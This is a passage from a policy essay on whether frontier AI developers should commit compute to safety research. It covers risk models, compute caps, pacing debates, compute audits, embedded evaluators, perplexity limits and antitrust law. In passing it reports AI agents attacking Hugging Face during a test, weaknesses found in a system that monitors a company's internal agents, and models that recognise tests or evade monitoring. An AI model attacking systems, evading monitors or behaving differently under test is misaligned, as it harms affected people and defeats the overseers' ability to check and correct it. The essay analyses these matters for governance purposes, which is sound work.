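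This third covers more than catastrophic risk, since it includes work on bias and on defences against influence campaigns. A company that put the other two thirds into capability research would spend twice as much on capabilities as on all of this work, although Bengio's group described the two amounts as "comparable".

### A cap and a nuclear analogy

Dean and Larsen would limit capability work instead of setting a minimum for safety. They estimate that capping this work at 15 percent of compute, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion" by about a year. They use that term for the very fast progress they expect once AI systems do most AI research.

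Capping one activity's share of compute does not determine where the freed compute goes. In Dean and Larsen's illustration of a 20 percent cap, most of it goes to customers, whose share rises from 19 to 51 percent. Research with little effect on capability rises only from 4 to 11 percent of compute, but that would be 37 percent of the compute left for research (11 of 30 points). The company would meet the one-third target, at least in compute, mainly because its other research had shrunk.

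In the forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes that companies promise to devote a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169. ptd bases the figure of a quarter on nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs.

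The choice of 205 is based on a comparison of two disasters. The post estimates the damage from the Chernobyl accident at $700 billion and the damage from the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion. It assumes that danger doubles with every five points on the index. Going from 169 to 205 is therefore 7.2 doublings, which would multiply the Binance losses by about 147, to $440 billion to $880 billion.

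ptd admits that this is a heavy simplification and calls the 25 percent "obviously, not enough", because 205 is close to the level at which the AI Futures Project expects AI to outperform top experts. The analogy has another weakness. A nuclear plant's safety budget buys containment buildings and backup cooling, which engineers already know how to build. That resembles the cost of running classifiers and monitors more than the cost of research on a problem that nobody has solved. The proposal's strength is political, since a company could accept it now without giving up any compute until its models improve. For the same reason, the company would not have shown that it is willing to pay.

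### How a share changes the pace

None of these targets comes with a calculation of how much risk it would remove. Gan's model supplies one, for the hypothetical developer that divides its compute 50, 5 and 45 percent between capability research, safety research and customers. It covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top experts. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 over the period, at the pace

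dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

Here K is the company's total compute and x is the share in capability research, so xK is the compute that drives progress. The factor φ(F) represents the help researchers get from their own models, and it grows tenfold by the end. The elasticity ε measures how strongly the pace responds to compute. Gan sets ε at one half, lets total compute double every six months, and fixes φ so that the period lasts 18 months if the shares stay as they are.

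Suppose the company moves 10 percentage points of its compute from capability research to safety research. The safety share triples, from 5 to 15 percent. The capability share falls from 50 to 40 percent, so capability research slows to the square root of 0.8, or about 89 percent, of its former pace. The period then lasts about 19.3 months. It would last more than 20 months if total compute weren't growing, because that growth makes up for part of the cut.

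If customers give up the 10 points instead, the pace doesn't change. They lose 22 percent of their compute but only about 12 percent of the value they get from it, because Gan assumes this value also rises with the square root of compute.

The table applies the proposed targets to the same company. It treats the one-third target as a share of research compute, although Bengio's group proposed it as a share of budgets.

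| Target | Who gives way | Capability | Safety | Customers | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 50% | 5% | 45% | 100% |
| A third of research | Capability research | 36.7% | 18.3% | 45% | 86% |
| A third of research | Customers | 50% | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| A quarter of all compute | Capability research | 30% | 25% | 45% | 77% |
| A quarter of all compute | Customers | 50% | 25% | 25% | 100% |
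| Capability capped at 15% | Capability research | 15% | 5% to 40% | 45% to 80% | 55% |

If the compute for safety research comes from what would have served customers, the targets of a third of research compute and a quarter of all compute produce the same allocation. The cap slows progress far more than the other targets do, but a company could comply with it without adding anything to safety research.

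### State risk and step risk

In Gan's model, the catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The danger per month is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

The first term, h(F), is state risk. A model in use has repeated chances to do harm, so each month at a given level of capability adds risk. The second term is step risk, which comes from creating a more capable model and depends on how far capability advances, regardless of how long that takes. Slower progress therefore increases total state risk without changing step risk.

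Safety knowledge, S, reduces both. Every increase of 0.69 in S halves the danger from then on. If H is all the danger added up over the period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Knowledge grows at the rate

dS/dt = σ × [½ + ½ × √(s/5%)],

where s is the safety share and σ is the productivity of safety research. Half of the learning at the starting share needs no dedicated compute, for example because a company learns from watching the models it has deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Tripling the share therefore speeds up learning by only 37 percent.

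When the company that moves 10 points of compute reaches the final level of capability, the danger attached to that level is 43 percent lower than with the original shares if the compute came from serving customers, and about 50 percent lower if it came from capability research. The second reduction is larger because taking compute from capability research gives knowledge more than five extra weeks to build up, and it already allows for the longer exposure to state risk. For nearly the same shares, Gan calculates that the probability of catastrophe over the whole period falls from 75 percent to 57.7 percent if the compute comes from serving customers and to 54.8 percent if it comes from capability research.

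In this model, slowing down is no longer the safer choice if safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes. The added exposure would then outweigh the added knowledge, and taking the compute from customers would reduce the danger more than slowing down would.

### Who should give way

The customers' loss has to count too. Gan compares the two options by how much service customers lose, either because they get less compute now or because better models reach them later. Which option takes less from them depends on how much of the freed compute they can use at the end of the takeoff period, when capability research no longer needs its half. If they can use all of it, their share jumps from 45 to 95 percent, so they lose a great deal of service with every month of delay. If they can use none of it, delay only makes them wait for better models.

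Gan finds that the break-even point, which he calls the funding threshold, is 63.5 percent. If customers can use more than that share of compute after the takeoff period, the developer should cut their compute during it. If they can use less, the developer should cut compute for capability research as well.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. For a company that starts with 65 percent of its compute in capability research, it rises to 97 percent, because losing one percentage point out of 65 slows research less than losing one out of 50. In that case, capability research should give way no matter how much compute customers could use. If the pace of research were proportional to compute, the threshold would fall to 41 percent, and customers should give way even if they could use none of the freed compute. Anthropic spends at least 73 percent of its compute on things other than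 paying customers, and Gan concludes that it should take extra safety compute from capability research. But the 73 percent figure overstates the company's research share, which could be below 64 percent, the level at which his answer changes.

Each further percentage point of compute taken from customers harms customers more than the last, so a developer that wants a very large safety share should also take some from capability research. Under the original assumptions, it should start doing so once customers have given up about 30 percent of their services.

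### How much, and when

The next table shows what customers gain from making larger sacrifices. Capability research stays at 50 percent throughout. In the last column, the safety share varies over the period, but the total sacrifice by customers is the same.

| Services customers give up | Safety share, if constant | Catastrophe, constant share | Catastrophe, best timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 75% | – |
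| 11.5% | 14.8% | 57.7% | 51.0% |
| 34.5% | 30.7% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| 69.1% | 45.7% | 31.2% | 30.0% |

The first 10 points added to the safety share reduce risk by about 17 percentage points, and the last 15 reduce it by about 10. At the largest sacrifice, Gan lowers the risk to 21 percent by also letting the company slow capability research, mostly near the start. Taking the little compute that customers have left would reduce risk much less.

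The 11.5 percent sacrifice amounts to about two months of average service during the takeoff period. It is less than 0.4 percent of the service provided over five years, which include the much better models that come later.

Timing safety research well lowers the risk from 57.7 to 51 percent with no additional loss to customers. The best schedule puts more than a third of all compute into safety research at first, then cuts the share in steps until it is back at 5 percent halfway to the final level of capability. At the original pace, that halfway point comes after about 15 of the 18 months, because research speeds up as the models improve. This schedule works best because knowledge gained early protects against all later danger, and customers lose least from giving up compute while the models they use are relatively weak. If the risk starts at 25 percent instead of 75, the same approach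 reduces it to 14 percent.

A pledge that saves most of the safety compute for its final year, as one source thought OpenAI's 20 percent pledge might, would get this backwards. Early research might study the wrong models, an objection Amodei raised to a slowdown in 2023. Gan allows for this. Under his other assumptions, raising safety's compute relative to customers' over time could be right only if safety research became more than about three times as productive between the start and the end of the period. That might happen if hidden goals appear only in the strongest models. But his period starts with AI that can already automate coding, so even the early research would study capable systems.

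### What the percentages rest on

Gan's model takes the probabilities of catastrophe as assumptions, so its results are not evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. The 75 percent figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The 25 percent figure is the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. Median answers in surveys range from 5 to 10 percent. The best schedule lowers a starting risk of 10 percent to 5.3 percent, and a starting risk of 5 percent to 2.6 percent.

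In each case safety research cuts the risk by a third to a half, but this result depends on Gan's assumption about how well the research works. He chose σ so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent, again following a judgement by the AI Futures Project. If a year's pause would achieve little, so would the larger safety share. The table below shows the effect of raising the safety share from 5 to 14.5 percent, with the increase taken from the customers' share, at different levels of safety research productivity and the same underlying danger.

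| Productivity of safety research | Risk at a 5% share | Risk at a 14.5% share |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the assumed level | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| Half | 93.5% | 88.4% |
| As assumed | 75.0% | 58.1% |
| One and a half times | 51.1% | 30.7% |

In the first row, nearly tripling the share has almost no effect. This complicates the argument that companies should spend more on safety research the more dangerous AI is. If the danger is high because the research works badly, spending a larger share on it would do little to reduce the danger.

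Capability spillover makes it harder to choose the best share in advance. Without spillover, a developer that fixes its share in advance ends up within 0.3 percentage points of the lowest risk that any constant share could achieve, across the 13 versions of safety research that Gan tests. If safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as capability research does, the gap can reach 5.9 points, even at the smallest sacrifice in the table of sacrifices above. The gap is mainly a missed opportunity, since the risk under the fixed share is hardly higher in that case, at 58.7 percent instead of 58.1. Because its safety research also brings better models to customers sooner, the developer could have spent considerably more on safety for the same loss of services.

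The model leaves out misuse and assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. It represents a rival only as a deadline that rules out any delay of more than 12 months. The results are most useful for showing which beliefs support which policy, and less useful for choosing between shares of, say, 15 and 20 percent.

### More compute or more time

The case for a large fixed share depends on how fast the returns to safety research diminish. Under Gan's square-root rule, a company that wants to triple its rate of learning must raise its safety share ninefold, from 5 to 45 percent. If returns did not diminish, 15 percent would be enough. If they diminished much faster, with an exponent of one fifth instead of one half, the company would need 243 times its original share, which is impossible.

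When extra compute adds little to safety research, a delay helps more, because researchers keep learning during it even if the safety share stays the same. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, defines pacing as intervening to delay the date at which AI reaches a given level of capability. By this definition, a company that moves compute from serving customers to safety research isn't pacing. Anyone who wants a third of budgets to go to safety without a slowdown therefore has to believe that safety research is limited by money and chips rather than time.

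The complaints of OpenAI's Superalignment researchers are some evidence for that belief, but researchers can't use more chips to find out whether their tests measure the right thing. Nobody has measured how returns diminish for frontier safety research. They probably diminish slowly for work that a computer can score, and faster for work that depends on new ideas or on evidence that takes a long time to gather.

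### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei concluded in September 2026 that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough. The attack on Hugging Face and AI's recent acceleration of AI research convinced him. If capabilities advance faster but safety research does not, a constant share for safety provides less protection before models reach each new level. He thinks even an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

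In November Amodei rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. He takes the harm delay can do seriously, in part because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Anthropic's steps so far would gain much less than a year. Lifland and colleagues estimate that its 14-day waiting period, if it applied throughout the takeoff, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. They estimate that a six-week delay to one of Anthropic's large training runs would put off dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though they suspect that their model somewhat understates the effect. Amodei wants governments to require a longer waiting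 period of everybody. His position therefore depends on a year or two of extra research being enough, and on governments acting in time to provide it. The second is more doubtful, since he also argues that one company can't slow down much alone.

### The case for stopping

The AI Futures Project rejects the first of those claims. Dean and Larsen think the year gained from their 15 percent cap would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover. They would use that year to put a more durable policy in place. Lifland and colleagues favour an immediate pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating a slowdown. If China seems determined to race regardless, they would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it.

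If alignment needs many years, the project's demand for a treaty follows almost automatically, since it estimates that a rival needs only about a year to catch up. Gan takes his 12-month limit on delay from that estimate. The project could be right about alignment but wrong that a pause would make an agreement more likely. China might take a pause as a sign of good faith, or as a chance to catch up first and then negotiate from a stronger position.

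Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues for stopping with the metaphor of a driver in thick fog who knows that the Grand Canyon is close but not where the edge is. Slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour will not save him, so he must stop. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström decided that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50 for the reduced speed. Even if six more generations of models each had to wait 14 days, the total delay would be only 12 weeks.

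In the metaphor, driving slowly teaches the driver nothing about the edge. Gan assumes instead that knowledge builds up steadily, partly from watching deployed models. Slowing down has real value if warnings like the attack on Hugging Face keep arriving well before a catastrophe, but Häggström is right if the first clear warning is the catastrophe itself.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes halting dangerous AI development as the most credible way to avoid human extinction. It wants governments first to build an "off switch", meaning the practical ability to stop this development, and then to enforce a long halt by controlling specialised chips. MIRI concedes that an international agreement to do this would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up America's lead and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse, though it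 thinks the present course creates more such openings.

MIRI is right only if states can control chips for as long as the research takes, even as better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs. Researchers must also be able to make progress without ever stronger models. Critics of a pause doubt this because, before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general system to study and mostly produced theory. The objection is weaker now. Amodei himself calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and a halt would leave researchers free to study them for years. They still couldn't be sure that what they learned would hold for a far more capable system, but a developer that merely slows down faces the same problem.

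### Protection outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that the share of resources a developer gives to safety matters so much. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity, whose effects took decades to spread because people and institutions had to change how they worked. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative and doubt that anyone can estimate its probability well enough to guide policy.

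They also think most defences against misuse belong outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, whereas a mail filter or a bank has much more context. They therefore favour resilience, such as stronger software security and better-prepared institutions, which would protect people whichever company's model an attacker used. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies, partly because a single failure at one of them could do great damage.

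Their argument is strongest for misuse, because many attackers can choose among many models and even the most careful developer protects only its own. It also avoids a weakness of the one-third target, which has no effect on companies that ignore it. For loss of control, the argument holds only if harm spreads no faster than adoption. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, before any customer had adopted them, and ordinary institutions had no chance to prepare, though the damage was minimal.

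A low estimate of the danger would not by itself justify ignoring the safety share. In Gan's model, a company that starts with a 5 percent risk can nearly halve it by giving up about two months' worth of customer services, and many people would accept that trade to make a permanent loss of control 2.4 percentage points less likely. To reject it, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to think that the risk is far below 5 percent, that safety research inside the companies hardly reduces it, or that the same money would do more good elsewhere. The last is the easiest to defend. Fixing old software in hospitals takes engineers and patience more than frontier chips, so a developer could pay for a good deal of it without changing how it divides its compute.

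## Could a commitment to mitigation research be checked or required by law?

A law could require developers to spend a certain share of their resources on safety research, or it could require them to show that a model is safe enough and let them decide how much research that takes. California and New York do neither. The European Union comes close to requiring proof of safety, but it sets no minimum for research.

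### What the law requires now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model may be dangerous, which mitigations it then applies, and how it reviews them before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessment with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But the company writes the framework itself, so weak mitigations satisfy the law as long as the company describes them honestly and carries them out.

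New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature had passed a stronger bill, which banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced the ban with duties much like California's, though New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which include loss of control and help with weapons. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter requires a company to define in advance how much risk is acceptable, and to keep developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the risk to be within that limit. The company must also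 send its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only this chapter.

The chapter also requires management to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk have appropriate resources, including staff, money and compute. This is the closest these laws come to a duty to spend. The code doesn't specify how much is appropriate, and those people would mostly assess and manage risk rather than do research. Its preamble encourages companies to advance the science of AI safety but doesn't require it.

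| Law | Publish and follow a plan | Show that risk is acceptable | Fund safety research | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | No | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, with the code | Yes | Yes, by the company's own criteria | No minimum | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if higher |

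The United States has no mandatory national rules for frontier developers. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* lists several bills before Congress, including a Stop Rogue AI Act and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency laws are no longer enough. The proposal would let the government block dangerous releases and fine repeat offenders a rising share of their worldwide revenue. Its main recommendations for developers cover testing, outside evaluation and security, but none sets a minimum for research.

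A company could still use California's law to bind itself. If it wrote a safety share into its framework, it would have to keep to that share or publish a change, with reasons, within 30 days. On the estimates given earlier, doubling Anthropic's safety compute would have cost another $320 million to $390 million in the first half of 2026, so a company that broke such a promise could save hundreds of times the maximum penalty for a single violation. It would have more to fear from bad publicity and investors who felt misled than from the fine.

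### Auditing a company's compute

A promised share of compute also needs somebody to check it. Dean and Larsen propose a scheme for this called Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, which has four steps:

1. **Log.** The company records every job its chips run: how many chip-hours it used, on what kind of chip, when, and for whom. For research, it also records the code and data, and any AI agent that started the job. When a model answers customers or staff, the log shows which model it was, how much text it handled and whether the exchange feeds into training. It includes the transcript unless the customer's contract forbids keeping one.
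2. **Classify.** The company converts its various chips to a common unit, then uses AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. It also estimates how much compute sat idle.
3. **Publish.** Perhaps every two weeks, it discloses the split, its methods, its likely error and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes some projects, for example 30, drawn at random from the research that it did not count as capability work. Larger projects have a higher chance of selection.
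4. **Audit.** An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

Lifland says the auditor must establish that the visible compute is doing what the company claims and that no other compute is hidden. He argues that almost any rule for slowing AI needs both checks. For instance, a ban on using a new model for research does little if the company can run that model on unmonitored chips.

The random sample is a cheap and powerful check on relabelling. If a tenth of the compute in the exempt category really belongs to capability research, the chance that at least one of 30 sampled projects is mislabelled is

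1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 percent.

This assumes that a reader would recognise a mislabelled project from its description. If readers recognised only one in five, the chance of catching at least one would fall to about 45 percent. More frequent reports would improve the odds, unless the same well-written description fooled readers each time.

Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding limit would give companies a strong motive to cheat. With additional measures, they think an auditor could keep the error to about 6 percent even then. If this means 6 percent of all the company's compute, the audit could confirm a large cut in capability research, such as their example of a cut from 66 to 20 percent. It would be far too imprecise to check most promises about safety research, because a company that reported using 4 percent of its compute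 for such research might really be using none, or 10 percent.

Other weaknesses have little to do with measurement. Executives might lie, or staff might hide work from them. A company could also technically comply with the scheme while doing capability research on computers outside its own records, or by stretching the definition of exempt work. Dean and Larsen want companies to explicitly deny these practices, first in their California frameworks and later in financial disclosures, where a false statement has more serious consequences. They expect this would make boards check their own companies more carefully. Dean and Larsen published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

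Agreements between rival states would need more than this. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* considers possible rules between China and the United States. It predicts that checking only totals, such as the fraction of compute used for training, would not be enough.

The scheme also measures restraint better than mitigation. It can show that a company has moved chips out of capability research, but people would have to rely on the 30 descriptions to judge whether the company then used those chips for useful safety work.

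### Evaluators inside the company

People can judge more than a company's logs if they have access to its staff and experiments. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and their training processes. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

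Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for such access. Outsiders have usually tested a model in its final form, shortly before release, so they could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier. Much of the risk also depends on things outside the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover all of its agents. METR and Redwood Research recently spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, though METR has not verified this.

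Within weeks, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), evaluators will be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to employees. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive such access and that SecureBio, which works on biological risks, was also an evaluator. The METR team has six people, with company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI has taken a smaller step with a pilot "towards embedded evaluations", announced in a notice accompanying Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026).

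METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the best test so far of what this access can achieve. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks. METR learned things Anthropic had not told the public. For instance, Brinsa notes that METR used figures from the company's private risk report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator.

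Anthropic's redactions kept most of the key evidence from readers, but the terms were better than in October, when the company could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. This time METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something and to say whether the findings depended on it, so readers at least knew where they had to trust the evaluators.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capability and safety work, which matters more for verifying a promised safety share. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic has said that it wants evaluators to monitor these figures, so it may only have postponed the work. But an evaluator working at a company's invitation cannot insist on finishing a check, as a regulator with legal powers could.

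Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check because it lacks independence, staff and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the team had been discussing a job with Anthropic during the November assessment. This person declined the offer, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work. METR takes no payment from Anthropic but accepts free use of its models. Accenture has a different conflict because its business includes helping clients deploy AI.

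The complaint about authority is the most serious. METR acknowledges that an evaluator that criticises its host too harshly may lose access. Legal authority isn't always enough either. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had found serious problems at the bank but had not made it fix them quickly enough. Embedded evaluators are good at discovering whether a company has kept a promise, but somebody else has to enforce it.

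### Rival limits

Amodei wants legal requirements, and his November essay sets out five principles for them: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without human involvement, and pacing. The speed limit would include his waiting period of 60 to 90 days for much stronger models. He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he would not let companies escape liability merely by complying with it. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, strongly agrees with him on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

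OpenAI's leaders would limit what models can do. As The Next Web reports, Altman and Brockman proposed on November 30 that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Their suggested yardstick comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training on a large body of data ("pretraining"), before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each of the N pieces of text that actually come next, then

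loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5's loss (a measure of prediction error) on OpenAI's unpublished code was about 0.99, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems when their loss on that code was about 0.76. Between those two points, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of code rose from about 37 to 47 percent.

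An attraction of the proposal is that it would make progress on mitigation research a condition for building stronger models. Companies would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Anthropic's old promise to pause had a similar effect. But somebody must define the milestone and decide when a company has reached it, and The Rupture Brief says Altman and Brockman name no outside verifier or government overseer.

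On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea but criticised the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he makes three objections. First, the measure does not capture what models learn from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Second, a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment.

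A developer could cheat by making a model worse at predicting text that customers never need, which would raise its loss but leave it just as useful. If the model gave one piece of text in every hundred a probability 22,000 times too low, its loss would rise by 0.1. That would cancel more than two fifths of the improvement between GPT-3.5 and the models that began solving open problems.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity. An auditor would spot this at once, but catching subtler versions would require auditors who can read the training code and data. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them, and could then advance very suddenly if the limit were lifted or broken. They would still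 welcome such a limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because companies could improve the standard later.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that among models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved over time. They improved at 52 percent of the speed of the best such models, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, which Ivanov is not sure of, a perfectly enforced limit would at most roughly halve the pace of progress.

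Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Tracking evasion is the most useful of these additions for mitigation research, since a company could respond by building better monitors instead of slowing down.

A separate dispute is over whether to limit compute or the use of new models. Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, prefers to block the use of new models inside the company until an assessment finds the risk acceptable. In reply, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) judges a cap on capability compute to be about as good or slightly better, and would ideally have both. A cap slows research immediately, while delaying the use of new models has more effect in the long run. A cap also frees chips that safety researchers might get, whereas a delay gives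 them early use of the best model but no additional chips.

### When rivals agree to slow down

Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would gain if all slowed down but would lose by slowing down alone. The obvious solution is an agreement to slow down together, but that may be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American companies to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements between competitors to limit output. EU law has a similar ban.

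Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In the 1970s an association of American engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap work would be dangerous. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1978, holding that the claim that competition is itself harmful is not a valid defence. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument. Informal encouragement from officials doesn't help much either, as the Court held in a 1940 case against a group of oil companies.

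Courts have some reason to be suspicious of joint safety research. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme as cover for a conspiracy to delay pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting to the conspiracy. AI developers that pooled their safety research could likewise secretly agree that none of them would adopt an expensive safeguard.

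Companies have several legal ways around the problem. Each can adopt common limits individually, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan. This becomes riskier if they negotiate the limits privately or make their promises conditional on one another. They can also lobby together for a law that binds them all, because American law protects joint petitions to the government. OpenAI and Anthropic did something like this in July 2026, when both supported a call for governments to coordinate a slowdown, according to Axios. Congress could also exempt pacing agreements. The Defense Production Act already protects some voluntary agreements that the government supervises, and officials used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies.

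A joint promise to spend more on safety research should be easier to defend than a joint promise to build weaker models, because it doesn't directly restrict any product. But a large enough minimum share for safety research would also limit output, by leaving less compute for serving customers and building better models.

### Paying for effort or for results

All these proposals either regulate what a company puts into its work or judge what comes out. The table compares five of them.

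| Rule | What it rewards | Easiest way to game it | Who must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety share | Any research that counts as safety | Relabel other research | An auditor with the compute logs |
| Cap on capability compute | Moving chips to other uses | Hide or relabel capability work | An auditor who can also find hidden chips |
| Limit on perplexity | Progress that the measure misses | Worsen the score deliberately | An expert who can inspect the training |
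| Waiting period for new models | Studying a model before building on it | Do research with another company's model | An auditor who can see all internal use |
| Proof of safety before release | Passing the assessment | Train the model to pass | An expert evaluator or regulator |

Under a minimum share for safety work, a breakthrough and a year of pointless experiments can count equally. The requirement can also penalize efficiency. If a company counted running its classifiers as safety work, making them far cheaper to run, as Anthropic did, would lower its safety share.

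Minimums can also become targets. From 2014, India required large companies to spend 2 percent of their profits on social causes. The economists Dharmapala and Khanna found that companies below that level raised their spending, but that large companies above it cut theirs. A legal minimum of 5 percent of research compute might therefore lead a company that already devotes 6 percent to cut back.

Requiring proof of safety avoids these problems, because a cheap mitigation counts for as much as an expensive one if it works equally well. It also makes the amount of research depend on the difficulty of the problem. A company can release a model soon if it is easy to make safe, but must keep working or give up if nobody knows how to make it safe. A law can also solve the problem that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, since competitors would face the same requirement.

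But such a requirement is only as reliable as the assessment. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and the assessment passes every safe model and a fifth of the dangerous ones. About 2 percent of the approved models will then be dangerous. If companies may adjust a rejected model and try again, with up to five attempts in total, and the adjustments change its test results but not its real behaviour, two thirds of the dangerous models will pass and the dangerous share of approved models will rise to about 7 percent. To prevent this, a regulator would have to limit attempts or change the tests each time.

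There is hardly any reliable way yet to assess misalignment, partly because models often recognise tests. Larsen and colleagues consider even a perplexity limit harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because perplexity is at least a definite number. A regulator who insisted on proof today might have to block every new frontier model, while a lenient one would approve whatever argument the companies could produce.

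A rule that required testing only before public release would have applied too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. The European code is better on timing because it covers development and internal use as well as sale.

A company preparing for an assessment has little reason to study dangers that the assessment does not cover. An assessor in 2027 would not fail a model for lack of research that only its successors will need in 2029. Requiring developers to spend a minimum share of their resources on mitigation research supports such work, along with findings that help every developer but earn their discoverer too little to be worth the cost. The case for regulating results is therefore strongest where good tests exist, as they do for classifiers that guard against weapons requests, while a minimum share is easiest to justify where researchers still have to invent the tests.

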